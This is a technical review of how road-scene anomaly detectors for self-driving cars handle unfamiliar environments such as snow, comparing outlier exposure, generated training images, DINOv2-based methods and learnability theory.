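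Methods for ordinary classifiers face a similar choice. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey, reports that adapting on test images with high entropy can hurt accuracy. For this reason, the method EATA updates the network only on images with low entropy. Applied to pixels, the same rule would exclude an uncertain mattress from the update, but it would also exclude the uncertain snowy road that most needs correcting, and it would still include a mattress classified as road with high confidence. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes AUTO, which raises entropy on unknown samples, whereas Tent lowers entropy. AUTO must first decide which samples are unknown, and a change of environment makes that decision unreliable.

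Restoring the original weights after each image limits how long such a mistake can last. When Gao and colleagues let the updates accumulate over the RoadAnomaly images, FPR95 was 67.88% with the images in one order and 50.77% in another, both worse than the 44.58% without adaptation. RoadAnomaly's photographs are unrelated to each other, so changes that help with one may harm the next. Consecutive frames from a car have more in common, which should make accumulated updates a safer way to adapt to the weather. But a stationary hazard also appears in frame after frame as the car approaches, so a wrong pseudo-label could be reinforced many times.

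A car could reduce the first risk by taking its statistics from frames recorded before the object came into view. Nado and colleagues found that reusing the statistics of one early batch for all later images with the same damage reduced accuracy only slightly. They tested this on whole-image classification. A car would also have to decide when the weather had changed enough to need new statistics.

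## What the detector saw in training

Many of the strongest road-scene detectors train on foreign objects pasted into Cityscapes images. This helps them find objects they have never seen, but the streets in those images are all dry and European. Adding other kinds of scene to the training data clearly reduces errors on unfamiliar roads, though researchers have rarely tested this with real objects in real bad weather.

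### Pasting objects into city streets

Outlier exposure trains a detector on examples from outside its class list, in the hope that it will then recognise other unknown things too. PEBAL does this in five steps, which come from *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*:

1. The developers start from COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. They drop every image that contains a Cityscapes class or an object from their test sets, and sample 297 of the rest.
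2. A program cuts objects out along their outlines and pastes them into Cityscapes training images.
3. The pasted pixels get an extra label, "anomaly", while all other pixels keep their usual labels.
4. Training adjusts only the network's final classification block, about 1.3 million weights, to lower the energy of normal pixels and raise that of pasted ones.
5. In use, the detector scores each pixel by its energy over the 19 known classes and smooths the resulting map.

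Meta-OoD, an earlier detector, trains on whole COCO photographs alongside Cityscapes instead of pasting COCO objects into street scenes. The PEBAL paper argues that this makes training unstable, because every pixel in the COCO photographs is anomalous, and that it shows objects without a street around them.

The energy part of the loss uses two margins. For a pixel with energy E, it is max(0, E + 12)² if the pixel is normal and max(0, −6 − E)² if it is pasted. At an energy of −9, both losses are 9, and training lowers the normal pixel's energy and raises the pasted pixel's. This part of the loss reaches zero once normal pixels have energies below −12 and pasted ones above −6.

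PEBAL also learns to abstain, which means assigning a pixel to the anomaly class when no known class fits. For a normal pixel with true class y, this part of the loss is −log(p_y + p_anomaly / E²). The published formula has raw logits in place of the probabilities p, which is probably a mistake, since logits can be negative. The divisor E² acts as a penalty for abstaining. At an energy of −12, the anomaly probability is divided by 144, but at −2 it is divided by only 4. Abstaining therefore lowers the loss much only where the energy already suggests an unknown object. On the Lost and Found test images, FPR95 was 8.9% with the energy loss alone, 3.8% with abstention at a fixed penalty, and 1.2% with both combined.

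Mask-level detectors also benefit from outlier exposure. *PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2025) lists the FPR95 on the whole image for three of them, with and without it.

| Detector | Lost & Found, without | Lost & Found, with | RoadAnomaly, without | RoadAnomaly, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 18.7% | 6.1% | 11.8% | 6.9% |
| EAM | 28.3% | 4.0% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| UNO | 6.8% | 1.3% | 9.2% | 7.4% |

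Outlier exposure removes 67% to 86% of the false alarms on Lost & Found, where the streets resemble Cityscapes, but only 20% to 42% on RoadAnomaly. UNO's figures understate the effect because even its version without outlier data uses synthetic anomalies.

### What the background teaches

The energy loss lowers the score of a normal pixel only if pixels like it appear in the training images. PEBAL's normal pixels all come from Cityscapes. Pasting adds variety to the objects in these images but doesn't change the streets, so nothing in PEBAL's training indicates that a snow-covered road or a gravel track should also score low.

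One of the developers' experiments suggests that the network learns more about the streets than about the objects. They repeated the training with outliers from a single randomly chosen COCO class, such as clocks or laptops. Over six runs, FPR95 on Lost & Found averaged 7.0%, compared with 5.1% when they used three quarters of the classes, and results varied between runs by about two points. Training on clocks can hardly teach a detector what lost cargo looks like, so it presumably learns a tighter boundary around Cityscapes pixels and gives a high score to whatever lies outside. That works well on a similar street, but on a country road much of the normal scene may also lie outside the boundary.

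Choosing a detector by its results on familiar streets can lead to the wrong choice. PEBAL's developers trained it on two sizes of the same segmentation network.

| PEBAL's network | Fishyscapes Static | Lost & Found | RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet38 | 1.5% | 4.8% | 44.6% |
| ResNet101 | 6.8% | 6.5% | 28.3% |

A carmaker who chose by the first two columns would pick WideResNet38, which has the much higher FPR95 on the unfamiliar scenes of RoadAnomaly.

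Pasted objects also differ from their surroundings in ways unrelated to their class. They were photographed with other cameras and in different lighting, and may have a visible edge where the program cut them out. A network could learn to detect these traces, which would raise its score on Fishyscapes Static because that test set also consists of objects inserted into Cityscapes images. The real objects in Lost & Found have no such edges, but PEBAL finds most of them, so it must have learned something else as well.

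### Pasting objects in the same style

To measure how much the difference in style matters, Zhang and colleagues redrew COCO objects in the style of Cityscapes images before pasting them. They used ISSA, an image generator that can redraw the content of one image in the style of another and was trained only on Cityscapes.

With the energy score, changing only the style of the pasted objects in training raised AP on Lost & Found from 52.3% to 69.9% and lowered FPR95 from 11.9% to 8.4%. Across all five scores tested, AP rose by 16 to 21 points and FPR95 fell by about three points. The network had evidently been relying considerably on style.

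Their detector's FPR95 remained far higher on RoadAnomaly than on Lost & Found, and they suspect the change of environment is the cause. For example, the detector flagged unfamiliar types of fence. Another image showed rocks on a stony track, and a network that has never seen such a track would need a higher-level understanding of the scene to tell the hazard from the surface. Redrawing the objects makes the training images more uniform and removes a misleading clue about objects, but it adds no information about other streets.

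Zhang and colleagues suggest combining outlier exposure with domain generalisation, which means training a network to label known classes correctly in environments it has not seen. They also point out that other teams benefited from pre-training on both Cityscapes and Mapillary Vistas, a larger collection of driving scenes, but did not test this themselves.

### Contrasting city streets with other scenes

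*Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) introduces RPL, a detector built because earlier ones did not generalize from city to country scenes. The researchers show PEBAL, an earlier detector, missing an object on one country road and flagging normal parts of others. They attribute these errors to earlier training losses that treat each pixel separately, so the network never compares an object with different kinds of surroundings.

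RPL leaves the segmentation network unchanged and adds a block beside it. If z stands for the features from the network's encoder, g for its next feature block, h for the final classifier and r for the new block, then

ordinary labels = h( g(z) )

anomaly scores = energy of h( g(z) + r(z) )

Training adjusts only r. On normal pixels, the second output is trained to match the frozen network's prediction. On pasted pixels, the loss is max(−E, 0), weighted by 0.05, which raises the energy until it reaches zero. The ordinary labels come from the frozen part, so their mean IoU on Cityscapes stays the same. In the same comparison, PEBAL lost 1.27 points and Meta-OoD lost 0.95.

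The second component, context-robust contrastive learning, brings in other surroundings. A small extra layer turns each pixel's features into a vector of 304 numbers. Training picks a pixel with vector r from a Cityscapes image with pasted objects and compares it with pixels from similar images and from untouched COCO photographs. In these photographs, the outlined objects count as foreign and everything else counts as normal. Let p be a pixel of the same kind as r (both normal or both foreign) and let each n be a pixel of the other kind. The loss is

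−log [ exp(r·p/τ) / ( exp(r·p/τ) + Σₙ exp(r·n/τ) ) ], with τ = 0.1

Suppose r is a piece of Cityscapes road, p is grass in a COCO photograph and n is a pasted sheep. If the similarity r·p is 0.5 and r·n is 0.8, the loss is about 3.05. If training swaps the two similarities, the loss falls to 0.05. The network therefore learns to group the grass with the road and separate both from the sheep, although no Cityscapes image shows a field like the one in the photograph.

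This definition of "normal" includes things outside the 19 classes, such as a kitchen wall in the background of a COCO photograph. RPL therefore learns something closer to telling background from objects than telling known classes from unknown ones. This probably helps on a country road, because unfamiliar fields and rock faces are mostly background.

The next table gives FPR95 on four test sets whose labels the organisers keep hidden.

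| Test set | Meta-OoD | PEBAL | RPL with contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | 8.6% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 35.1% | 7.6% | 2.3% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 15.0% | 40.8% | 11.7% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.8% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

Meta-OoD does poorly on the Lost & Found streets and fairly well on the web photographs, and PEBAL does the reverse. RPL has the lowest error on all four. Liu and colleagues state that RPL's FPR95 on RoadAnomaly is 10.5 points lower than PEBAL's. That figure matches the ResNet101 version of PEBAL. In their table, RPL's FPR95 is 26.8 points lower than that of the WideResNet38 version.

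They also varied which pixels the contrastive loss compares, which shows how much of the gain comes from the new surroundings.

| Picked pixels come from | Compared with pixels from | Lost & Found FPR95 | RoadAnomaly FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrastive loss | – | 3.8% | 30.7% |
| City images | City images | 4.3% | 25.8% |
| COCO photographs | COCO photographs | 7.0% | 21.0% |
| City images | Both | 2.5% | 17.7% |
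| Both | Both | 4.9% | 19.6% |

With city images alone, the contrastive loss lowers FPR95 on RoadAnomaly by five points. Adding COCO photographs to the comparison set lowers it by another eight. Training on COCO alone helps on RoadAnomaly but nearly doubles the error on Lost & Found, so the detector needs both kinds of image. The backgrounds may not account for all of the gain, because the photographs also show the foreign objects in their natural surroundings, without cut edges.

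The RPL paper did not test weather separately. The detector had a high FPR95 on the ComsAmy photographs in clear weather as well as in storms, which suggests that learning from COCO backgrounds does not prepare it for every landscape.

### More driving datasets

A more direct remedy is to train on streets from more places. In a supplementary experiment, Liu and colleagues continued RPL's training on two collections of driving scenes, Mapillary Vistas (20,000 images) and WildDash2 (4,255 images), for ten passes over each. DenseHybrid, an earlier detector that uses outlier exposure, also has a version trained with this extra data. The table shows FPR95 on the hidden test sets.

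| Detector | Training streets | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseHybrid | Cityscapes | 62.3% | 6.0% |
| DenseHybrid | Cityscapes, Vistas, WildDash2 | 9.8% | 0.2% |
| RPL | Cityscapes | 11.7% | 0.6% |
| RPL | Cityscapes, Vistas, WildDash2 | 6.2% | 0.4% |

Adding the extra streets to training improved DenseHybrid by more than 50 points on RoadAnomaly21. With Cityscapes alone, it was far behind RPL, but with the extra streets it overtook the version of RPL trained without them. Much of its apparent weakness was therefore probably due to a lack of varied normal scenes in training. On the two Fishyscapes sets, RPL's FPR95 changed by at most 0.03 points. This would be expected if the new data mainly helps the detector on unfamiliar streets, since the Fishyscapes streets were already familiar.

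Part of the gain may instead arise because the extra images show some of the objects that the tests count as unknown. Vistas labels 66 categories and WildDash2 labels 80, while Cityscapes labels 19. Leaderboards that mix detectors trained with and without the extra data also make it hard to tell a better method from a larger training set.

### Generating new streets and new objects together

Training a network to handle new environments can make it worse at detecting anomalies. In *Generalize or Detect?*, Gao and colleagues randomly changed the colour, contrast, sharpness and geometry of the training images, a standard way to make a network less sensitive to appearance. On a test set with fog, rain, snow and night, the average IoU for known classes rose from 46.9% to 48.6%, but FPR95 for unknown objects worsened from 55.5% to 72.8%. A plausible reason is that a network trained to assign odd-looking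 pixels to known classes also assigns odd objects to them.

Outlier exposure produces the opposite mistake. Gao and colleagues observe that detectors trained this way give high scores to known objects that look different, such as cars in new colours or pedestrians in unfamiliar clothes. They suggest training the network on images that each contain both unknown objects and known objects with an unfamiliar look, with labels that tell the two apart.

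One method starts with the label map of a Cityscapes image, which records the class of each pixel, and pastes in the outline of a foreign object from ADE20K, a general image collection. ControlNet, an image generator that can follow a label map, then draws a complete new picture. A text prompt specifies the foreign object, one of 100 cities, one of five kinds of weather, and day or night. Because the generator draws the street and the object together, the object has no cut edge and shares the light of the scene. A filter discards pictures in which the object is missing or has turned into something from the class list.

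The loss then compares scores. Let u_o be the score of a foreign pixel, u_i that of a normal pixel in the original image and u_c that of the corresponding normal pixel in the generated image. The three terms are

max(λ₁ − (u_o − u_i), 0) + max(λ₂ − (u_o − u_c), 0) + max(λ₃ + (u_c − u_i), 0)

and the margins λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are 10, 5 and 5 for the pixel-level network. Suppose that a clear road scores −12, the same road under generated snow scores 0 and an object scores −2. The first term is zero, because the object already outscores the clear road by ten. A loss that compared objects only with Cityscapes streets would have nothing left to correct here, even though the snowy road outscores the object. The second term is 7 and the third is 17, and both push the snowy road's score down. As printed, the third term reaches zero only when the generated pixel scores at least λ₃ below the original,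 which goes further than the stated aim of similar scores.

Gao and colleagues train the detector in two stages. They first freeze the network and learn only a new set of weights for the anomaly score. They then fine-tune the features as well, adding the usual labelling loss for known classes. They leave out the 20% of generated pixels with the highest labelling error, because the generated images sometimes don't match the label map.

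The generated images alone were not enough. The table gives FPR95 on RoadAnomaly.

| Detector | Pasted COCO objects, its own training | Generated images, its own training | Generated images, two-stage training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPL | 17.7% | 21.9% | 16.1% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 13.5% | 22.4% | 7.5% |

With their original training methods, both detectors flagged more normal pixels after the switch to generated images, although AP rose slightly for RPL and by almost six points for Mask2Anomaly. Gao and colleagues describe Mask2Anomaly's results as a consistent improvement, which is true of AP but not of FPR95 in this comparison. They argue convincingly that RPL flagged more normal pixels because its block learns what is normal by copying the frozen network's predictions, which are often wrong in a generated snowstorm.

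Another test measured how much the new environments add when the two-stage training stays the same. Training on images with new objects but unchanged streets gave an FPR95 of 10.3% on RoadAnomaly. A mixture of images with either new objects or new streets gave 9.3%, and generating new objects and new streets together in one step gave 7.5%. The new environments helped, but most of the improvement over Mask2Anomaly's 22.4% came from the training method.

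### Tests in real weather with artificial objects

Two of the test sets in *Generalize or Detect?* have labels for both known classes and anomalies. ACDC-POC contains 200 real street images in fog, rain, snow or darkness, with foreign objects added by an image generator. MUAD is fully synthetic, and Gao and colleagues used 240 of its images. All the detectors below use the same type of pixel-level network and were trained on Cityscapes. RobustNet is a domain generalisation method that reduces the network's sensitivity to style.

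| Method | ACDC-POC, FPR95 | ACDC-POC, average IoU | MUAD, FPR95 | MUAD, average IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 55.5% | 46.9% | 72.8% | 29.5% |
| Random image changes | 72.8% | 48.6% | 81.1% | 29.4% |
| RobustNet | 62.7% | 47.4% | 58.6% | 32.2% |
| PEBAL | 14.4% | 45.6% | 47.6% | 29.1% |
| RPL | 1.2% | 46.4% | 24.5% | 29.9% |
| Gao and colleagues | 1.0% | 54.1% | 18.7% | 31.3% |

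On ACDC-POC, the new method has almost the same FPR95 as RPL, and its main advantage is in labelling known classes. Gao and colleagues report the largest gain for a single condition at night, where average IoU is 35.4% against RPL's 24.4%. In fog, RPL labels known classes slightly better. The two methods are further apart on MUAD, where AP is 36.1% for the new method and 27.7% for RPL.

These low error rates are hard to reconcile with the earlier tests. PEBAL had an FPR95 of 97% in simulated smog but only 14% on ACDC-POC, even though the ACDC-POC backgrounds show real bad weather. That weather may be milder than the simulated smog. The painted objects may also be easier to find, because they come from an image generator and fog may not dim or blur them as it would a real object. In that case, ACDC-POC is a better test of whether a detector avoids false alarms on snowy streets than of whether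 it finds real objects in snow.

In further tests, the way objects were added to images did affect Mask2Anomaly's score. When trained with pasted COCO objects, it had an FPR95 of 2.0% on Fishyscapes Static, whose test objects are also pasted in, and 3.6% on ACDC-POC. With Gao and colleagues' generated images, the figures were 7.2% and 1.1%. But training on Cityscapes images with objects painted in by the same technique as in ACDC-POC gave no similar benefit, as the FPR95 on ACDC-POC was 7.6% or 8.4%, depending on the version. Those images show the usual Cityscapes streets, so the variety of weather in the generated images probably mattered more than any resemblance between training and test objects.

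### Training gains from ClimaDrive

ClimaDrive generated the ClimaOoD test set, as well as 10,230 training images with the same variety of weather and roads. Unlike the previous method, it chooses a place for each object before drawing it. It proposes boxes within the drivable area, with larger boxes closer to the car, and then paints an object into the chosen box.

In the *ClimaOoD* paper, Liu and colleagues compare four detectors trained on their original data and on these images. The next table gives FPR95.

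| Detector | Lost & Found, original → ClimaDrive | RoadAnomaly, original → ClimaDrive |
|---|---|---|
| RPL | 2.52% → 2.78% | 17.75% → 14.32% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 9.31% → 7.86% | 13.94% → 11.59% |
| UNO | 6.86% → 5.79% | 6.88% → 5.42% |
| RbA | 3.97% → 3.52% | 6.07% → 5.21% |

Including RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21, FPR95 fell in 14 of the 16 comparisons, though most of the improvements were modest. Both exceptions were for RPL, on Lost & Found and on RoadObstacle21, where FPR95 rose from 0.09% to 0.12%. Mask2Anomaly improved on RoadAnomaly but did worse with Gao and colleagues' images, so generated data can help an existing detector without a new loss function, at least with some generators.

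ClimaOoD also separates the effect of generated images from that of varied environments by training RPL on three sets of equal size. FPR95 on RoadAnomaly21 was 7.22% with the original data, 6.85% with generated images of city streets in clear weather, and 5.98% with images of all road types and weather conditions. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from adding other environments. However, the 7.22% is close to the 7.18% that the RPL paper reports for the ten public validation images, and far from its 11.68% on the 100 hidden test images. The comparison therefore probably rests on ten photographs, and one or two of them could easily account for a one-point difference.

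None of the four test sets isolates the effect of weather, so these results cannot show that training on generated rain helps in real rain. ClimaOoD's own test images would not be a fair check either, because the developers selected them from the training images.

### Detectors that rebuild the scene

Other detectors use a generative model to find anomalies. They label the image and then redraw it from the labels. If the network has labelled a mattress as road, the redrawn image shows asphalt there, and comparing it with the camera image reveals the mattress.

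The approach depends on a generator that can draw the current street. In a snowstorm, a generator trained only on dry streets would draw a dry street, and almost every pixel would differ from the photo. Published results on unfamiliar scenes are poor, although they do not separate this cause from others. In Vojíř and colleagues' comparison on RoadAnomaly, Image Resynthesis, an early detector of this kind, has an FPR95 of 63.6%. SynBoost, a later one that also uses outlier exposure, has 67.8%. PEBAL's developers say the part that compares the drawing with the photo needs retraining whenever the segmentation network changes. On their hardware, SynBoost took 1.95 seconds per image and PEBAL took 0.55.

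### PixOOD and general-purpose image features

PixOOD avoids outlier exposure. Vojíř and colleagues argue that using any stand-in for unknown objects, such as COCO cut-outs, assumes something about what anomalies look like, which contradicts the meaning of "anomaly". Their detector instead relies on DINOv2, a network that learned general visual features from a very large number of unlabeled photographs. They keep DINOv2 fixed and use it to turn each patch of 14 by 14 pixels into 1,024 numbers.

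Two measurements then reduce each patch to a point in a plane. One is the highest class logit from a small network trained on the known classes. The other is the distance from the patch's features to the nearest stored example, with up to 1,000 examples stored per class. Storing many examples helps because patches of the same class can look very different, as a car's wheel and windscreen do. On the road surface of three test sets, mean FPR95 was 3.5% with a single average per class and 1.6% with 1,000 examples. The Mahalanobis distance also uses a single average per class, which may be one reason it does so badly on unfamiliar scenes.

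PixOOD fits one bell curve to the training points in this plane, assumes a very broad one for unknown objects, and ranks patches by the ratio between the two. A final score of 0.95 means that only 5% of the training data looks as unfamiliar as the patch. Designers can therefore set a threshold without any examples of anomalies, but like any threshold set on familiar streets, it may be wrong in a new environment.

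This is one of the few detectors whose developers deliberately tested it in a changed environment. On the Indian streets of ISSU, it was stable on the road surface but not on whole images. For whole images, the journal version adds a unified model that makes one decision over all classes instead of one per class. Its FPR95 is 28.6% after training in India and 50.0% after training on Cityscapes. Both are better than the earlier version's, but the change of country still raises the error by three quarters, so general-purpose features do not solve the problem for cluttered scenes.

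On RoadAnomaly21, the unified model has an FPR95 of 25.0%, compared with 2.0% for UNO. Vojíř and colleagues found that PixOOD flags mountains, forests and a view of a city because Cityscapes contains nothing similar. They do not regard these detections as plain errors, since some applications need a detector to flag whatever differs from its training data. For a car on a mountain road, though, such detections have the same effect as false alarms.

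### Objects that the training data already contained

Detectors trained on large image collections may have already been trained on the kinds of objects that the test counts as unknown. PEBAL's COCO sample excluded the object types in its test sets. RPL's sample excluded only images with Cityscapes classes, which left 46,751 photographs. COCO includes horses, cows, sheep and dogs, and many of the anomalies in RoadAnomaly are animals. Some of RPL's gain on RoadAnomaly could come from having been trained to treat animals as anomalies.

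PEBAL's results with a single class of outliers suggest that overlap between training outliers and test anomalies matters little on Fishyscapes, but the PEBAL paper does not include the same experiment on RoadAnomaly. Overlap is harder to rule out when the training outliers are generated. An image generator can draw a sofa on a highway only because it has learned what sofas look like, and ClimaDrive deliberately covers 93 types of object, including animals and furniture.

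DINOv2 differs because it was trained without labels and was never taught which objects are foreign to a road. Still, its features probably represent a horse far better than a rarely photographed piece of machinery. A car's detector can use any knowledge that improves safety, including what it learned about objects in pretraining, but a low error rate on horses and sofas may overstate how well it finds rare debris. Researchers could check this by reporting FPR95 separately for object types that appear in the training collections and for those that do not.

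## Whether one score can tell a new object from a new environment

More varied training images reduce false alarms on unfamiliar roads. A better scoring formula cannot replace them, because images from a single environment do not show which changes in appearance are harmless. A detector has to get that information elsewhere, such as from other images, a second camera or its designers' assumptions.

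### Two worlds that fit the same training images

Suppose a detector is trained only on Cityscapes, and the car's camera then records a white patch on the road unlike anything in those images. The patch could be snow, which should be labeled road, or a foam board that fell off a van, which fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes. The detector gives the patch the same score in either case, because its training and the patch's appearance are the same. If that score is above the threshold, the detector raises a false alarm on the snow, and if it is below, the detector misses the board.

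Randomizing the decision does not solve the problem either. If the detector flags the patch with probability q, its error rate is q in the snow world and 1 − q in the foam world, so at least one of the two is 50% or more. This is true no matter how many Cityscapes images are collected.

It rests on four premises:

1. The training images come from one environment, and none shows anything like the patch.
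2. The detector receives the same input in both worlds.
3. The detector has no other knowledge that favours one world.
4. The detector has to work in both worlds.

Snow and foam rarely look identical in a sharp photograph, so the second premise looks too strong. But a difference in texture helps only if the detector can tell which texture belongs to the road. If snow is grainy and foam boards are smooth, a detector that scores smooth patches higher than grainy ones has an AUROC of 100%. In a place where smooth white frost covers the road and grainy insulation falls off lorries, the same detector has an AUROC of 0%. Cityscapes is equally consistent with both places, so a detector can't learn from it which texture belongs to the road.

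Designers can drop the fourth premise if they know how common each case is. If snow patches are 1,000 times as common as foam boards, flagging the patch is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. Designers can't learn how common each case is from the training images either.

### When unknown objects are learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, ask when an algorithm can learn to detect unknown inputs after training only on known ones. They call a pair of distributions, one of known classes and one of unknown classes, a domain. The algorithm trains on samples from the known distribution and is tested on a mixture of both. The task is learnable over a set of domains if some algorithm's expected error approaches the best possible error as the training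 set grows, at a rate that holds for every domain in the set.

Out-of-distribution detection is not learnable over the set of all domains for any detector that can divide inputs into known and unknown in more than one way. This is because known and unknown classes can overlap, so the same input can come from either.

Fang and colleagues prove that the task remains unlearnable even without overlap if the detector's family of functions meets three conditions. For every input, at least one function in the family flags it. The family has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of answers it can produce. And there is no limit on how many inputs its functions can accept.

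For fully connected networks with the softmax or energy score, the task without overlap is learnable at some network size if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Camera images technically meet this condition, but the number of possible colour images with two million pixels has more than 14 million digits. With finitely many inputs, a detector could succeed by accepting exactly those it has already received, but collecting enough of them would take an impractical amount of driving.

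All these theorems assume that test images of known classes come from the same distribution as the training images. A snowy road violates that assumption, so the theorems describe how hard it is to detect unknown objects only when the environment is the same as in training. The two worlds add a separate difficulty, which more training data does not reduce.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, come closer to the two-worlds argument. They let the algorithm keep drawing examples until it has enough, even if nobody can fix that number in advance. Without overlap, the task is still not learnable in general, because infinitely many domains fit any finite sample. They also list extra assumptions that affect whether it is learnable.

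| Assumption | Learnable with as many examples as needed | Learnable with a number fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap of more than τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the region of known inputs has a limited size |
| No overlap, and the density of the known or the unknown inputs varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the region of known inputs has a limited size |
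| No overlap, and the region of known inputs is convex (anything between two known inputs is also known) | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the known inputs have a probability density | Yes | No |

Their basic algorithm flags an input if it would be unknown in any domain that fits the training examples. It would flag the white patch, since the foam world fits Cityscapes. The algorithm never misses an unknown object, but it also flags every snowy road.

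If a gap of more than τ separates known from unknown inputs, the algorithm accepts exactly the inputs within a distance τ of some training example. The result in snow depends on the measure of distance. Suppose a foam board covers 3,000 pixels and snow covers 700,000, and both brighten each pixel they cover by the same amount. In Euclidean distance between images, the snowy street is √(700,000/3,000), or about 15, times as far from the dry street as the street with the board is. Any τ large enough to accept the snowy street also accepts the street with the board. A useful distance would have to be small for snow and large for unfamiliar objects, and Cityscapes alone gives no way to find one.

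### What the usual scores measure instead

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that small changes to the scoring formula will not fix detectors built on classifiers. Distance scores measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training images, while softmax and energy scores measure whether the network is uncertain which known label fits. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

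They trained a network to classify whole images as aeroplanes, cats or trucks, which it did with about 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, close to guessing. Training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. The same mechanism applies to road scenes, because training a network to tell road from sidewalk and car does not require it to learn what distinguishes snow from foam.

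A network can also be uncertain about the label of a familiar image. Some ImageNet photographs show several labelled things at once, and the network's uncertainty separated them poorly from unknown objects, with an AUROC of only about 60%. Snow over a kerb causes the same kind of uncertainty.

Li and colleagues also tested how much ignoring irrelevant features would improve detection with the Mahalanobis distance. They kept only the feature directions that best separated ImageNet from one set of unknown images, and AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others. A designer who expects snow could drop the features that respond to it, but would need images of snow to find them.

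A density model estimates how common an input was in training, but a more accurate one does not always detect unknown inputs better. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which known values follow a bell curve centred at 0 and unknown values follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the known values ranks each value by its distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, in effect ranks the values from left to right and reaches 92.1%. If the unknown values were centred at −2 instead, the same model would reach only 7.9%.

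By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is unknown are proportional to p(x | unknown) / p(x | known), and a density model estimates only the denominator. The best ranking therefore also depends on where the unknown values lie, which cannot be learned from any amount of known data.

*Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that how rare an image is also depends on how the data is encoded. For any outlier, some reversible change of encoding moves it into the middle of the data. Such a change leaves the ratio of the two densities the same, because it scales both by the same factor. The paper concludes that choosing a representation is largely equivalent to choosing a model of the anomalies. PixOOD's developers reject stand-in anomalies on principle, but on this argument their choice of DINOv2 features and a broad bell curve for unknown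 objects makes a similar assumption about what anomalies look like.

### What can break the tie

Training in several environments removes the first premise. If some training images show snowy lanes labeled "road", the detector has evidence that a white surface can be road. In Cityscapes, the label "road" almost always comes with asphalt in daylight, so a network can learn to identify road by the look of that surface. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) distinguish features that define a class from features of the environment it appears in. They report that detection became much worse as the training labels correlated more strongly with environmental features. Images from several environments weaken that correlation.

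But the network may then accept a flat foam board as road too, much as random changes to the training images worsened anomaly detection. Gao and colleagues report that combining existing techniques for coping with new environments and for finding unknown objects does not solve this. The combined models coped with weather but still flagged known objects that looked different. The scenes that Gao and colleagues generate teach the network which differences matter, but only for the weather and objects that the generator produces.

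Training on examples of unknown objects has similar limits. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "unknown" class that contained cups and skyscrapers. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as unknown but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. Li and colleagues give driving as a case where the unknown things differ every time.

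Pretraining on large photo collections removes the third premise. Such collections contain both snow and packaging, so the network's features can distinguish them. The detector still needs the information that snow can lie on a road that is safe to drive on, whereas foam boards are obstacles. A large network does not guarantee good features either. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on DINOv2 features of both known and unknown images, although a real detector would not have the unknown images for training. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult test set was more than five points below perfect.

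Measuring height removes the second premise, because the board sticks up from the road and a dusting of snow hardly does. A stereo camera sees each point from two positions, and the shift between the two views grows as the point gets closer. Let f be the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the lenses, H the camera's height above the road and Z the distance to the object. The top of an object of height h then differs in shift from the road surface that it hides by

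Δ = f · B · h / (Z · H)

For a stereo camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a baseline of 0.2 m, mounted 1.2 m above the road, the disparity of a board 5 cm high differs from that of the road by 1.7 pixels at 10 metres but only a third of a pixel at 50 metres. For a mattress 20 cm high, the difference at 50 metres is 1.3 pixels. A patch of snow 5 cm deep gives the same signal as the board, so height separates a mattress from thin snow better than it separates a foam board from a small drift. Fresh snow also has little texture for a stereo camera to match. A laser scanner (LiDAR) measures distance directly, but falling flakes can reflect its pulses.

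Successive frames give similar geometry, since a raised point moves through the image differently from the road behind it as the car approaches. They also show which things move by themselves, which helps distinguish a deer crossing the lane from settled snow. But motion alone doesn't identify hazards, because a mattress lies still, while drifting snow, spray and blown leaves move and are mostly harmless. Waiting for more frames also takes time, and a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in half a second.

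All these methods fail on a sheet of ice for a different reason. Ice is part of the weather, its correct label is road, it has almost no height and it does not move. A low anomaly score is therefore correct for the detector's class list, yet the car may be unable to stop. Training on more snowy images could even make the detector more confident that icy road is normal. Ice needs a separate check, such as a measurement of tyre grip.

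### Whether snow should raise an alarm

Researchers also disagree about what a detector should report in snow. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, hold that a known class in a new environment should count as normal. They argue that treating a new environment as a sign of the unknown contradicts the main goal of machine learning, generalising beyond the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for image classification, adopts the same definition and gives the example of a blurry photo of a dog, which should still count as a dog.

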